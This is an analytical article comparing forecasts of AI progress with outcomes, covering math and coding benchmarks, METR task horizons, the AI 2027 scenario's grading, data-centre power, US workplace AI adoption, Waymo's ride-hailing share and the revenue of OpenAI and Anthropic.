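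AI models have also done well on Tier 4, the hardest tier, which the panel's question left out. OpenAI's latest family of models scored 98% on its 43 problems in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

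A reader of the institute's article pointed out that this test is small. The hard set then held 15 problems, so a forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than those models combined. That makes the jump less dramatic, but the forecast was for another year of progress and GPT-5.2 exceeded it within weeks. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight of 15 problems.

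The panel's members also disagreed considerably, which the medians don't show. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030. In Todd's comparison, though, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most.

#### Why a well-informed panelist went too low

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel but still underestimated AI's near-term progress on FrontierMath. He forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which AI had passed before that year began. His forecast of 97% for 2030 looks reasonable now.

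Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster rate would last, so he often placed his forecasts about halfway between the old rate and the new one. Forecasters trained in base rates learn to do this when a short run of data looks unusual, because unusual runs tend to end. The faster rate continued, and he now thinks he also gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration.

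The other reason is that forecasters may think in percentage points while AI improves by a constant factor. Going from 2% to 4% on a test is then as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but someone who sees a gain of two points expects about two more. Scores on a hard new benchmark will seem to rise slowly and then jump, even though the underlying rate never changed. Scores have to level off near 100%, but this mistake explains how a forecaster could be sensible about 2030 and far too low for 2026. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

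### Open problems in mathematics

A high benchmark score doesn't prove that AI can do anything new, because people already know the answers. That objection applies much less to the panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%.

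AI seems to have solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. There is no such doubt about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published only the code, 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a machine check every step of an argument.

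Other people could check the result without understanding it, and dozens compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the standard formal version of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers, accepted the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November.

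Whether the experts did badly on this question depends on how strictly one judges their timing. Judged only on whether AI would do it by 2040, a forecast of 60% was on the right side of 50%, and its Brier score of 0.16 is better than the 0.25 for a coin toss. But spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance is about 6% a year, so most of these experts must have thought it very unlikely this soon. Todd gave it 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

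AI researchers as a group were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. The only prominent person he names who predicted it is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

The wording of the panel's question did make success easier. Substantial help from AI counted, so the months that Alpöge spent guiding Claude do not disqualify the result, and one solved problem was enough. Benchmarks instead measure a success rate over a fixed set of problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They chose the problems for difficulty and interest, gave each system $300 per problem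 and allowed no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four systems solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom object that developers announce successes without saying how many problems their systems failed to solve, how much they spent or how much mathematicians helped. This is a good reason not to infer from the Riemann proof that AI can now settle most open questions on request. It does little to defend the forecasts, because the forecasters had been asked about a single success. By October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

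### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds at 80% of tasks that would take a skilled programmer two hours, though the model itself may take much less time.

When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast, and it represented most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by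 the end of the year.

These forecasts closely match an older, slower trend. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, doubling every 210 days gives 3.5 hours at the end of December, the same as the superforecasters' median. Doubling every 135 days gives 5.6 hours. Greenblatt's estimates are for tasks at 50% success, so the comparison is rough, and panelists may have reached their numbers some other way. In October, Todd considered his own forecast of six hours on track. If that forecast is right, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of 1.7, a log error of about −0.8.

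However, the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. The median superforecaster expected a model to reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The institute set a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercial system must outdo the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasters had to predict when most panelists will agree that such a system exists, so the question has some of the same problems as the earlier one about rapid progress.

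Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than experts had. Among people who answered both the first and eighth surveys, superforecasters' average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-level scale, compared with 0.20 for experts. Part of this was catching up, because superforecasters had started lower. Still, they had shown by 2026 that they could learn from their errors on AI.

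The forecasts were still somewhat cautious. If the horizon were 3.5 hours at the end of 2026, as the forecasters themselves expected, it would reach eight hours by about September 2027 even at the slow historical rate. The median forecast of 2028 is a little later than that, and the experts' forecast of 2030 is much later.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Anyone who always makes high forecasts will look skilled in a year when AI advances faster than people expected. The cautious forecasts therefore need to be compared with those of people who expected rapid progress, whose own forecasts had mixed results.

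The AI Digest volunteers made their forecasts around the end of 2024 for the end of 2025. While they were forecasting, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised several of the starting scores, so two benchmarks in the table have a range.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert's result | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
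| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |

FrontierMath allows the most direct comparison with the LEAP panel. The AI Digest volunteers expected fast progress in mathematics, and their median forecast, made a year ahead, was less than one percentage point off. Todd was optimistic by the panel's standards. He forecast the same benchmark about eight months later, with more information, but expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than the volunteers had expected at the end of 2025. General forecasting skill can't explain the difference, because the volunteers were mostly early in their careers and few had a strong forecasting record.

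Epoch AI read the reasons volunteers had written for the forecasts with larger errors. On Cybench, some volunteers had pointed to the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they feared scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, where the volunteers' forecasts were too high, they had argued that coding suited the new reasoning models and that companies trained specifically for this test. Epoch finds those arguments sound and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The excellent result on RE-Bench is less secure, because the final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks and two strong competitors had no score.

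Within this group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The latter were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. So among people who followed AI closely, those who were sceptical about the long run were no worse at predicting the next year's scores. One reason is that some sceptics fully expect benchmark scores to rise but doubt what those scores mean.

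The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than these volunteers did, and at first events moved more slowly than it predicted. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, measured how fast each quantity was moving relative to its predicted path. A multiplier of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half the predicted speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the predicted speed.

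The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was among the least accurate. The scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. AI's estimated contribution to the speed of research was also lower than predicted, mainly because the writers concluded that their starting estimate had been too high. Most of the scenario's descriptions were more accurate than its numbers. It described AI agents in 2025 as impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and already changing the work of programmers.

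The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the 65% depends on several choices they made. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where events had mostly kept pace with the forecast. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Task length could also be graded in two ways. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, but that graph contained an error. Measured against a typical path from their model, progress was 1.04 times as fast.

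*AI 2027* modestly overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025, but most of its critics underestimated progress by more. It described a jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within 2027. At 65% of the forecast speed, that jump would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By contrast, in spring 2026 the median expert on one panel still expected AGI around 2050.

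At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. It didn't, and he concluded that progress that year was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Todd suggests that the leaders of AI companies also expected advances slightly too early, and that events they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

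The *AI 2027* team moved its forecast dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of actual progress to 70–90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted.

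The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold, which would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before November, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given only an even chance of this happening before 2029.

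New dates are forecasts, not outcomes, so they can't show that anyone was wrong. The speed-up is better evidence because it has already happened. Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November 2026. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure is at the low end, the model's error is much smaller. If the central estimate is right, some of the most bullish forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve.

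### Computing power and electricity

Forecasts of computing power are worth checking separately from forecasts of capability. Computing power should be easier to predict than the score of a model nobody has trained yet, because developers have to order chips and build data centres well in advance.

Through 2025, computing power mostly grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, with the possible exception of the size of training runs. The scenario expected much larger runs, but the AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading company had carried out one substantially larger than the run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The project is very uncertain about this because companies reveal so little about training.

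LEAP asked for forecasts of the total power capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, which it defined as drawing at least 100 megawatts each. Their capacity was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the median superforecaster 86 and the public 83. The expert and superforecaster figures imply annual growth of about 17% and 16%, a difference that the Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish from chance.

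All three medians fall within the range of 62 to 108 gigawatts that the International Energy Agency projected for the same date, and the superforecasters' figure is within one gigawatt of the midpoint. The superforecasters may have adopted an official projection or reached a similar figure on their own. Relying on such a projection would be sensible here, because construction takes years and an agency tracks the projects. The outcome is not yet known.

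By contrast, the experts expected a large change in AI's electricity use. Their median forecast was that training and running AI would use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from a baseline of about 1%, and 12% in 2040. A sevenfold rise within a few years does not look like status-quo anchoring. It is also consistent with the slower growth in data-centre capacity, because data centres do much besides AI and AI can take a growing share of their work. This forecast, too, cannot be checked yet, because its first target date is 2030.

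Neither quantity measures how much computing the electricity can support, which also depends on chip efficiency. A forecaster could therefore be right about both and still be wrong about the growth of computing power.

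## Forecasts of AI use at work and in services against outcomes

The LEAP panelists who underestimated FrontierMath scores also forecast how much Americans would use AI at work. Their answers are a fair test of whether forecasters do better on adoption than on capability, because the same people answered both questions in the same format. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 4% of US work hours at the end of 2025, 8% at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar answers, according to Murphy and colleagues, while the median member of the public expected 10% in 2030.

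The median expert predicted a ninefold rise in about six years, to 18% from the 2% that the organisers had given panelists as the current figure.

Many of the panelists' written reasons were about how quickly AI would spread. Those with high forecasts pointed out that Microsoft, Google and Adobe were building AI into programs people already used, and one thought the technology didn't need to improve at all. Those with low forecasts replied that most organisations change slowly, and that bartenders and plumbers have little use for a chatbot. Some doubted the current models, but the argument was largely about firms and jobs, where Narayanan and Kapoor would also have focused it.

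### How the survey measures use

The organisers plan to settle the question with the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The survey has run since 2020 and has included questions on generative AI since August 2024 (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). About 5,000 people answer each quarter, of whom roughly 3,500 have jobs.

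Respondents come from a commercial pool of about 15 million people who take surveys for small payments. The pool is not a random sample of the country, so the researchers invite a representative mix and weight the answers to match the government's monthly labour survey. The results also agree with official figures that the sampling did not target, such as those for hours worked, earnings and working from home. This suggests the sample is sound, but respondents still have to estimate their own use of AI.

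The share of assisted hours covers everyone with a job, so people who never use AI lower it. One panelist noted that if AI helps a lawyer finish a five-hour brief in 30 minutes, it is unclear whether that counts as 30 minutes of assisted work or five hours. If AI takes over a job completely, there are no work hours left to assist. The measured share could therefore level off even as AI does more of the work.

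### The work-hours forecast so far

Generative AI assisted 4.1% of work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Steady growth from 4.1% to the experts' forecast of 18% would have put the share at about 5.9% by then, so use was slightly ahead of the forecast. If the share kept growing at the same pace, about 33% a year, it would reach nearly 10% by the end of 2027, compared with the forecast of 8%.

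The next reading was lower, at 5.3% for August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey. Growth from 4.1% to 5.3% is about 16% a year, and at that pace the share would be about 6.5% at the end of 2027. With one more quarter of data, the forecast that had looked too low now looks too high.

| Share of US work hours | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
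| Survey result | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Steady growth from 4.1% to the experts' 18% in 2030 | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| Steady growth from 4.1% to the public's 10% in 2030 | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Steady growth between the experts' own forecasts of 4% (end of 2025) and 8% (end of 2027) | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The public's forecast was the most cautious of the three groups', and the August result falls almost exactly on its path. The experts' path to 18% fits the May result better, but it assumes steady growth from 4.1%, which the experts did not predict. They predicted 4% at the end of 2025 and 8% two years later, and the May and August results are both above the line between those points.

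The August fall may be noise. The survey is fairly small, and its results for particular groups change implausibly from quarter to quarter. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the share for scientific occupations rises from 3.2% to 12.7% in two quarters and then falls to 10.1%. Bick and colleagues also report a rise from 1.6% to 8.2% in six months for administrative and support services. The national average is steadier because it draws on many more people, but it can still move by chance. The figures are not seasonally adjusted, and the survey's estimate of time saved by AI also dipped in the summer of 2025 before recovering.

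The end of 2025 is the only target date that has passed. If the share grew steadily between the late-2024 and mid-2026 readings, it was about 5.5% at that date, so the median expert's forecast of 4% was probably too low by about a quarter. The same experts forecast a score of 31% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Todd gives the best score as 40%, which makes that forecast too low by a little under a quarter. Relative to the outcomes, the panel underestimated adoption by about as much as capability.

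The adoption forecasts for 2027 have so far held up much better than the benchmark forecasts, though more than a year remains. The experts expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath by the end of 2027. It had already scored 94% by September 2026, although on a corrected version of the test. AI use has not reached 8% of work hours, but it still could by the end of 2027.

### The effect of the wrong baseline

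The experts on the panel were given a baseline of 2%, about half the revised figure of 4.1%. From that baseline, they expected use to double by the end of 2025 and grow ninefold by 2030. The same growth from 4.1% would have produced forecasts of about 8% for the end of 2025 and 37% for 2030. No reading up to August 2026 is as high as 8%. So the experts probably expected faster growth than has occurred, and the low baseline offset much of the error.

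Some panelists may instead have estimated the level directly, by asking how many jobs involve writing or data and how often people in those jobs would use AI. A higher baseline would then have mattered less. The question was also inconsistent. It gave the baseline as 2%, but the background text just above that line gave a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, with a midpoint of about 3.4%, so a careful reader could have started from the midpoint. At least one panelist did rely on the 2% figure, comparing "current usage (2% of work hours)" with the nearly half of all tasks that AI might speed up, and concluded that explosive growth lay ahead.

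Either way, status-quo anchoring does not explain the forecast's success so far. Someone who knew the revised figure and predicted no change would have been too low by 35% in May 2026 and by 23% in August. The experts and superforecasters did better because they expected a large increase.

### Widespread but shallow use

The average of 5% or 6% mostly reflects many people using AI now and then, rather than a few using it all day. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five detailed occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but only one occupation in six exceeds 70%.

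They reached the same conclusion about individual tasks. The survey shows each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asks which ones they do and which they use AI for. For two-fifths of tasks, more than 20% of the people who do the task use AI for it, and the share doesn't exceed 70% for any task. A separate Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026 found that 50% used AI in their jobs at least occasionally and 13% used it daily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

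The national figures also give a rough estimate of how much the typical user relies on AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. If these workers accounted for all the assisted hours and worked average hours, AI assisted about 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. The same calculation for late 2024, when about 28% used it weekly, gives roughly 15%. Most of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users.

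Even if every American worker used AI as much as today's weekly users do, about 16% of work hours would be AI-assisted, short of the 18% that experts forecast for 2030. To reach 18%, workers would have to use AI for more of their work than today's weekly users do.

Bick and colleagues found that workers with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, and that workers whose jobs include tasks where AI is common are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-off effort, which people make for one obviously useful purpose before trying others. Enthusiasts might both start early and use AI for many tasks, which would produce some of the same pattern without any learning. But the researchers also found that influences on adoption at work, which they consider plausibly independent of personal enthusiasm, predict use outside work.

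People with similar work differ in how much they use AI, which also bears on the dispute between Patel and his opponents. If one accountant uses AI to prepare a report and another with the same task does not, the models' missing abilities can't fully explain the difference. Clerical workers use AI less than researchers predicted from the content of their tasks, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers with more autonomy tend to use it more than predicted. Both findings suggest that workplaces prevent some use that current models could support.

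Patel could reply that we should expect shallow use of tools that help with parts of a job and cannot learn the rest. The survey can't rule that out because it records whether people use AI for a task and not how much of the task AI completes.

### Firms' forecasts of their own use

Businesses also forecast their own AI use when the US Census Bureau regularly asks them whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared those expectations with actual use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms had expected, then briefly faster, and most recently close to expectations.

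In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% within six months. TechInformed reports that the share grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, more than 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' forecasts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, although accuracy varied greatly between industries. Two points is a small error only if adoption is high or changing fast. The share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 points in a year, or 68%, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), which implies a rise from about 6% to just under 10%. That is roughly two points every six months, so a six-month forecast of no change during that year would have had about the same error as the firms' average.

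The firms' latest forecast was better. It missed the mid-2026 figure by about one percentage point. About 18% of the firms used AI at the end of 2025, and predicting no change from then would have missed by about three points.

In November 2025, partway through this series, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The new wording covers uses such as drafting letters or screening job applications, so the change probably explains some of the rise to 18%. Comparing firms' expectations under the old wording with their use under the new would make them look more cautious than they were.

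Firms also know their own plans and can help make their forecasts come true. A manager who predicts that the company will use AI by summer may already have signed the contract. This may be why the recent forecasts were accurate, and it limits what they can show about the value of base rates. The early forecasts are more revealing because, even with inside knowledge, firms made the familiar error of expecting a new technology to arrive too soon. In late 2023, they expected about twice as much growth in AI use as they achieved. A rule of lowering firms' forecasts to correct for that error would have failed later, when growth exceeded expectations.

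Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to predict their own AI use, but they want a longer data series before concluding so. Nearly three years of data contain only a few separate six-month periods.

### Driverless ride-hailing

A driverless taxi service takes longer to expand than software because it needs cars, depots and permission from each city or state. LEAP asked forecasters what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles that need no human driver within their area of operation. Murphy and colleagues report that experts gave median forecasts of 7% for 2027 and 20% for 2030, while superforecasters gave 2% and 8%. This was one of the largest disagreements between the two groups.

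The organisers used Waymo's share of US ride-hailing trips as their baseline. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, or about 36,000 a day. That was 0.27% of the estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips Americans took each day. By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That is about 0.5% of trips if the total has not changed. Including other driverless services would raise the figure, and growth in total trips would lower it.

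| | Share in 2027 | Share in 2030 | Annual growth needed from late 2026 to reach the 2030 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% | 2.4-fold |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 2.1-fold |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 1.9-fold |
| Waymo's growth since April 2025 continues | 0.9% | about 3% | 1.6-fold |

All three groups look too optimistic about 2027. The experts' forecast would require a 13-fold increase in little more than a year, and the superforecasters' nearly a fourfold increase. The 2030 forecasts are still possible, since a new competitor or a cheaper car could change the rate of growth. For now, the superforecasters are closest, and this is the clearest case so far of a more cautious group predicting adoption more accurately. They still expected rapid growth, from 0.27% to 8% in six years.

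In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, explains how he forecast the growth of driverless rides. He read about Waymo's history and the usual S-shaped curve of adoption, in which slow early growth gives way to a steep climb. He then assumed that they would double every year and made no further adjustment. Starting from 0.27%, three doublings give his forecast of 2.2% for 2027, and six give his forecast of 17.3% for 2030. His 2030 figure was more than twice the superforecasters' median, so he was not a typical sceptic.

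One expert calculated from the planned growth of Waymo's fleet that the company would provide 1.4% of rides by January 2028 and 18% three years later. The expert then raised the forecast because Tesla had the factories to put five times as many cars on the road. Mayland thought such forecasts gave too little weight to regulation and the work of expanding city by city. He compared AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly.

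Even his trend of annual doubling was too fast. Waymo's rides took about 19 months to double. If they had doubled every year from April 2025, its share would have reached about 0.8% by November 2026 instead of 0.5%.

The superforecasters' median may partly reflect a published projection. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* also gives roughly 8% of the US market for 2030, based on a fleet of about 35,000 cars, and Mayland says he consulted a Goldman Sachs analysis. There was also good reason to expect delays. In McKinsey's *Where to next?*, industry experts expected most uses of driverless vehicles one to two years later than in a 2023 survey, with large-scale robotaxi service moving from 2029 to 2030.

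Mayland had considered an accident followed by a regulatory backlash as one way his forecast might fail. Something close to that happened in November 2026, although Waymo says nobody was hurt. Several of its cars drove into a section of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

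Both explanations for slow adoption apply here. The cars lacked a capability, since they failed at something an ordinary driver can do. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles also found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, but this good average did not prevent the ban. Regulators responded to the kind of mistake the cars made, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect where errors can be dangerous.

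Without freeways, many airport and suburban trips take longer, which could slow growth even where the cars still run. Mayland had warned that one flat year makes a big difference to an exponential forecast. If Waymo's rides stayed at their present level until late 2027, they would then have to grow about 2.4-fold a year to reach 8% of trips by the end of 2030. That is as fast as they would have to grow from now to reach the experts' forecast of 20%.

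## Forecasts of AI revenue and investment against outcomes

Forecasts of AI use at work have been fairly accurate so far, and forecasts of driverless rides look too high. Revenue forecasts, however, have been too low. Even the AI Digest volunteers, who were far from cautious, underestimated how much customers would pay for AI in 2025.

### The forecasts for 2025

The volunteers forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, a log error of about −0.9. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had misread the question or started from an outdated figure. It concluded that neither fully explained the error, and that the main reason was how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues grew.

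Respondents may have confused annualized revenue with full-year revenue, and the full-year figure is lower when sales are rising. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine referred explicitly to annualized revenue, two clearly meant the full year and 22 were vague. Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey, pointed out that the confusion would have had little effect on the forecasts because the survey gave an annualized starting figure. Anyone who multiplied that figure by an expected growth rate got an annualized forecast, whatever they thought the number meant.

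Ajeya Cotra forecast AI revenue of about $17 billion, having misread the question as asking about the full year. Total revenue for 2025 did come out very close to $17 billion, and at first she thought the misreading explained her error. But she writes on Planned Obsolescence that she then realised she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so reading the question correctly would not have changed her answer.

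The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. On a log scale, the old baseline therefore accounts for just under half of the forecast's error.

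The rest comes from growth that was faster than the forecasters expected. Many of them wrote that they were extending a trend of two or three times a year, which was a fair reading of the data. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined growth of OpenAI and Anthropic at 3.1-fold in 2024 and nearly fivefold in 2025. Even a forecaster who started from the right baseline and extended the 2024 trend exactly would therefore have been about a third too low.

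Most of the remaining error came from Anthropic. If both companies had grown 3.4-fold in 2025, OpenAI would have reached about $19 billion and Anthropic about $3 billion. OpenAI actually reached about $20 billion and Anthropic $9 billion. The volunteers' growth rate was nearly right for OpenAI, which made up most of the total, but Anthropic, which was much smaller, grew tenfold. Forecasters who extend a combined trend can easily miss such growth, because a small company hardly affects the total until it becomes large.

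The *AI 2027* scenario also came close on OpenAI's revenue. It predicted revenue of $18 billion for the leading company at the end of 2025, which AI Futures Project graded as slightly too low. But the scenario came out in April 2025, several months after the volunteers had answered, and it had to forecast only one company. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its forecasters understood AI revenue better than the volunteers did.

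### How the companies count revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI record revenue from sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Anthropic's model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Accountants accept either method, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic's finances who estimated that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6–10%. That is less than $1 billion of the $9 billion Anthropic had reached by the end of 2025, which is too little to explain the volunteers' $14 billion underestimate.

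Annualized revenue is also an informal measure. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic adds 13 times its usage fees from the past 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscription fees. One strong month can therefore raise the total considerably, and the total can include money from customers whom the company later finds breaking its rules. OpenAI has declined to explain its method.

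Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing in November 2026 make it possible to compare its annualized revenue with its revenue under standard accounting rules. Revenue under those rules was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Annualized revenue at the end of that quarter was about $71 billion. The two figures agree well, because sales had been rising and the rate at the end of the quarter should be somewhat above the quarter's average.

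OpenAI has published no such accounts, and reports of its revenue conflict. In late September, Mills (2026) reported that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing sources familiar with the company's finances (*Scoop: OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The lower figure is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's third-quarter sales of $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*).

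### The forecasts for 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, and reached $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's is about $50 billion, which brings the combined total to roughly $131 billion, more than four times the three-company total at the end of 2025.

Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, 3.6 times the 2025 figure. She gave a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She had learned from her earlier miss, and this forecast was too low by much less. People in the industry were further off. *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey* reports a poll of more than 300 people at an AI conference, mostly AI company founders, along with investors and journalists.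 Their median forecast for OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2026 was $30 billion.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome or latest figure | Log error (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest volunteers | Three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.9 |
| Cotra | Three companies, end of 2025 | $17 billion | $30.4 billion | −0.8 |
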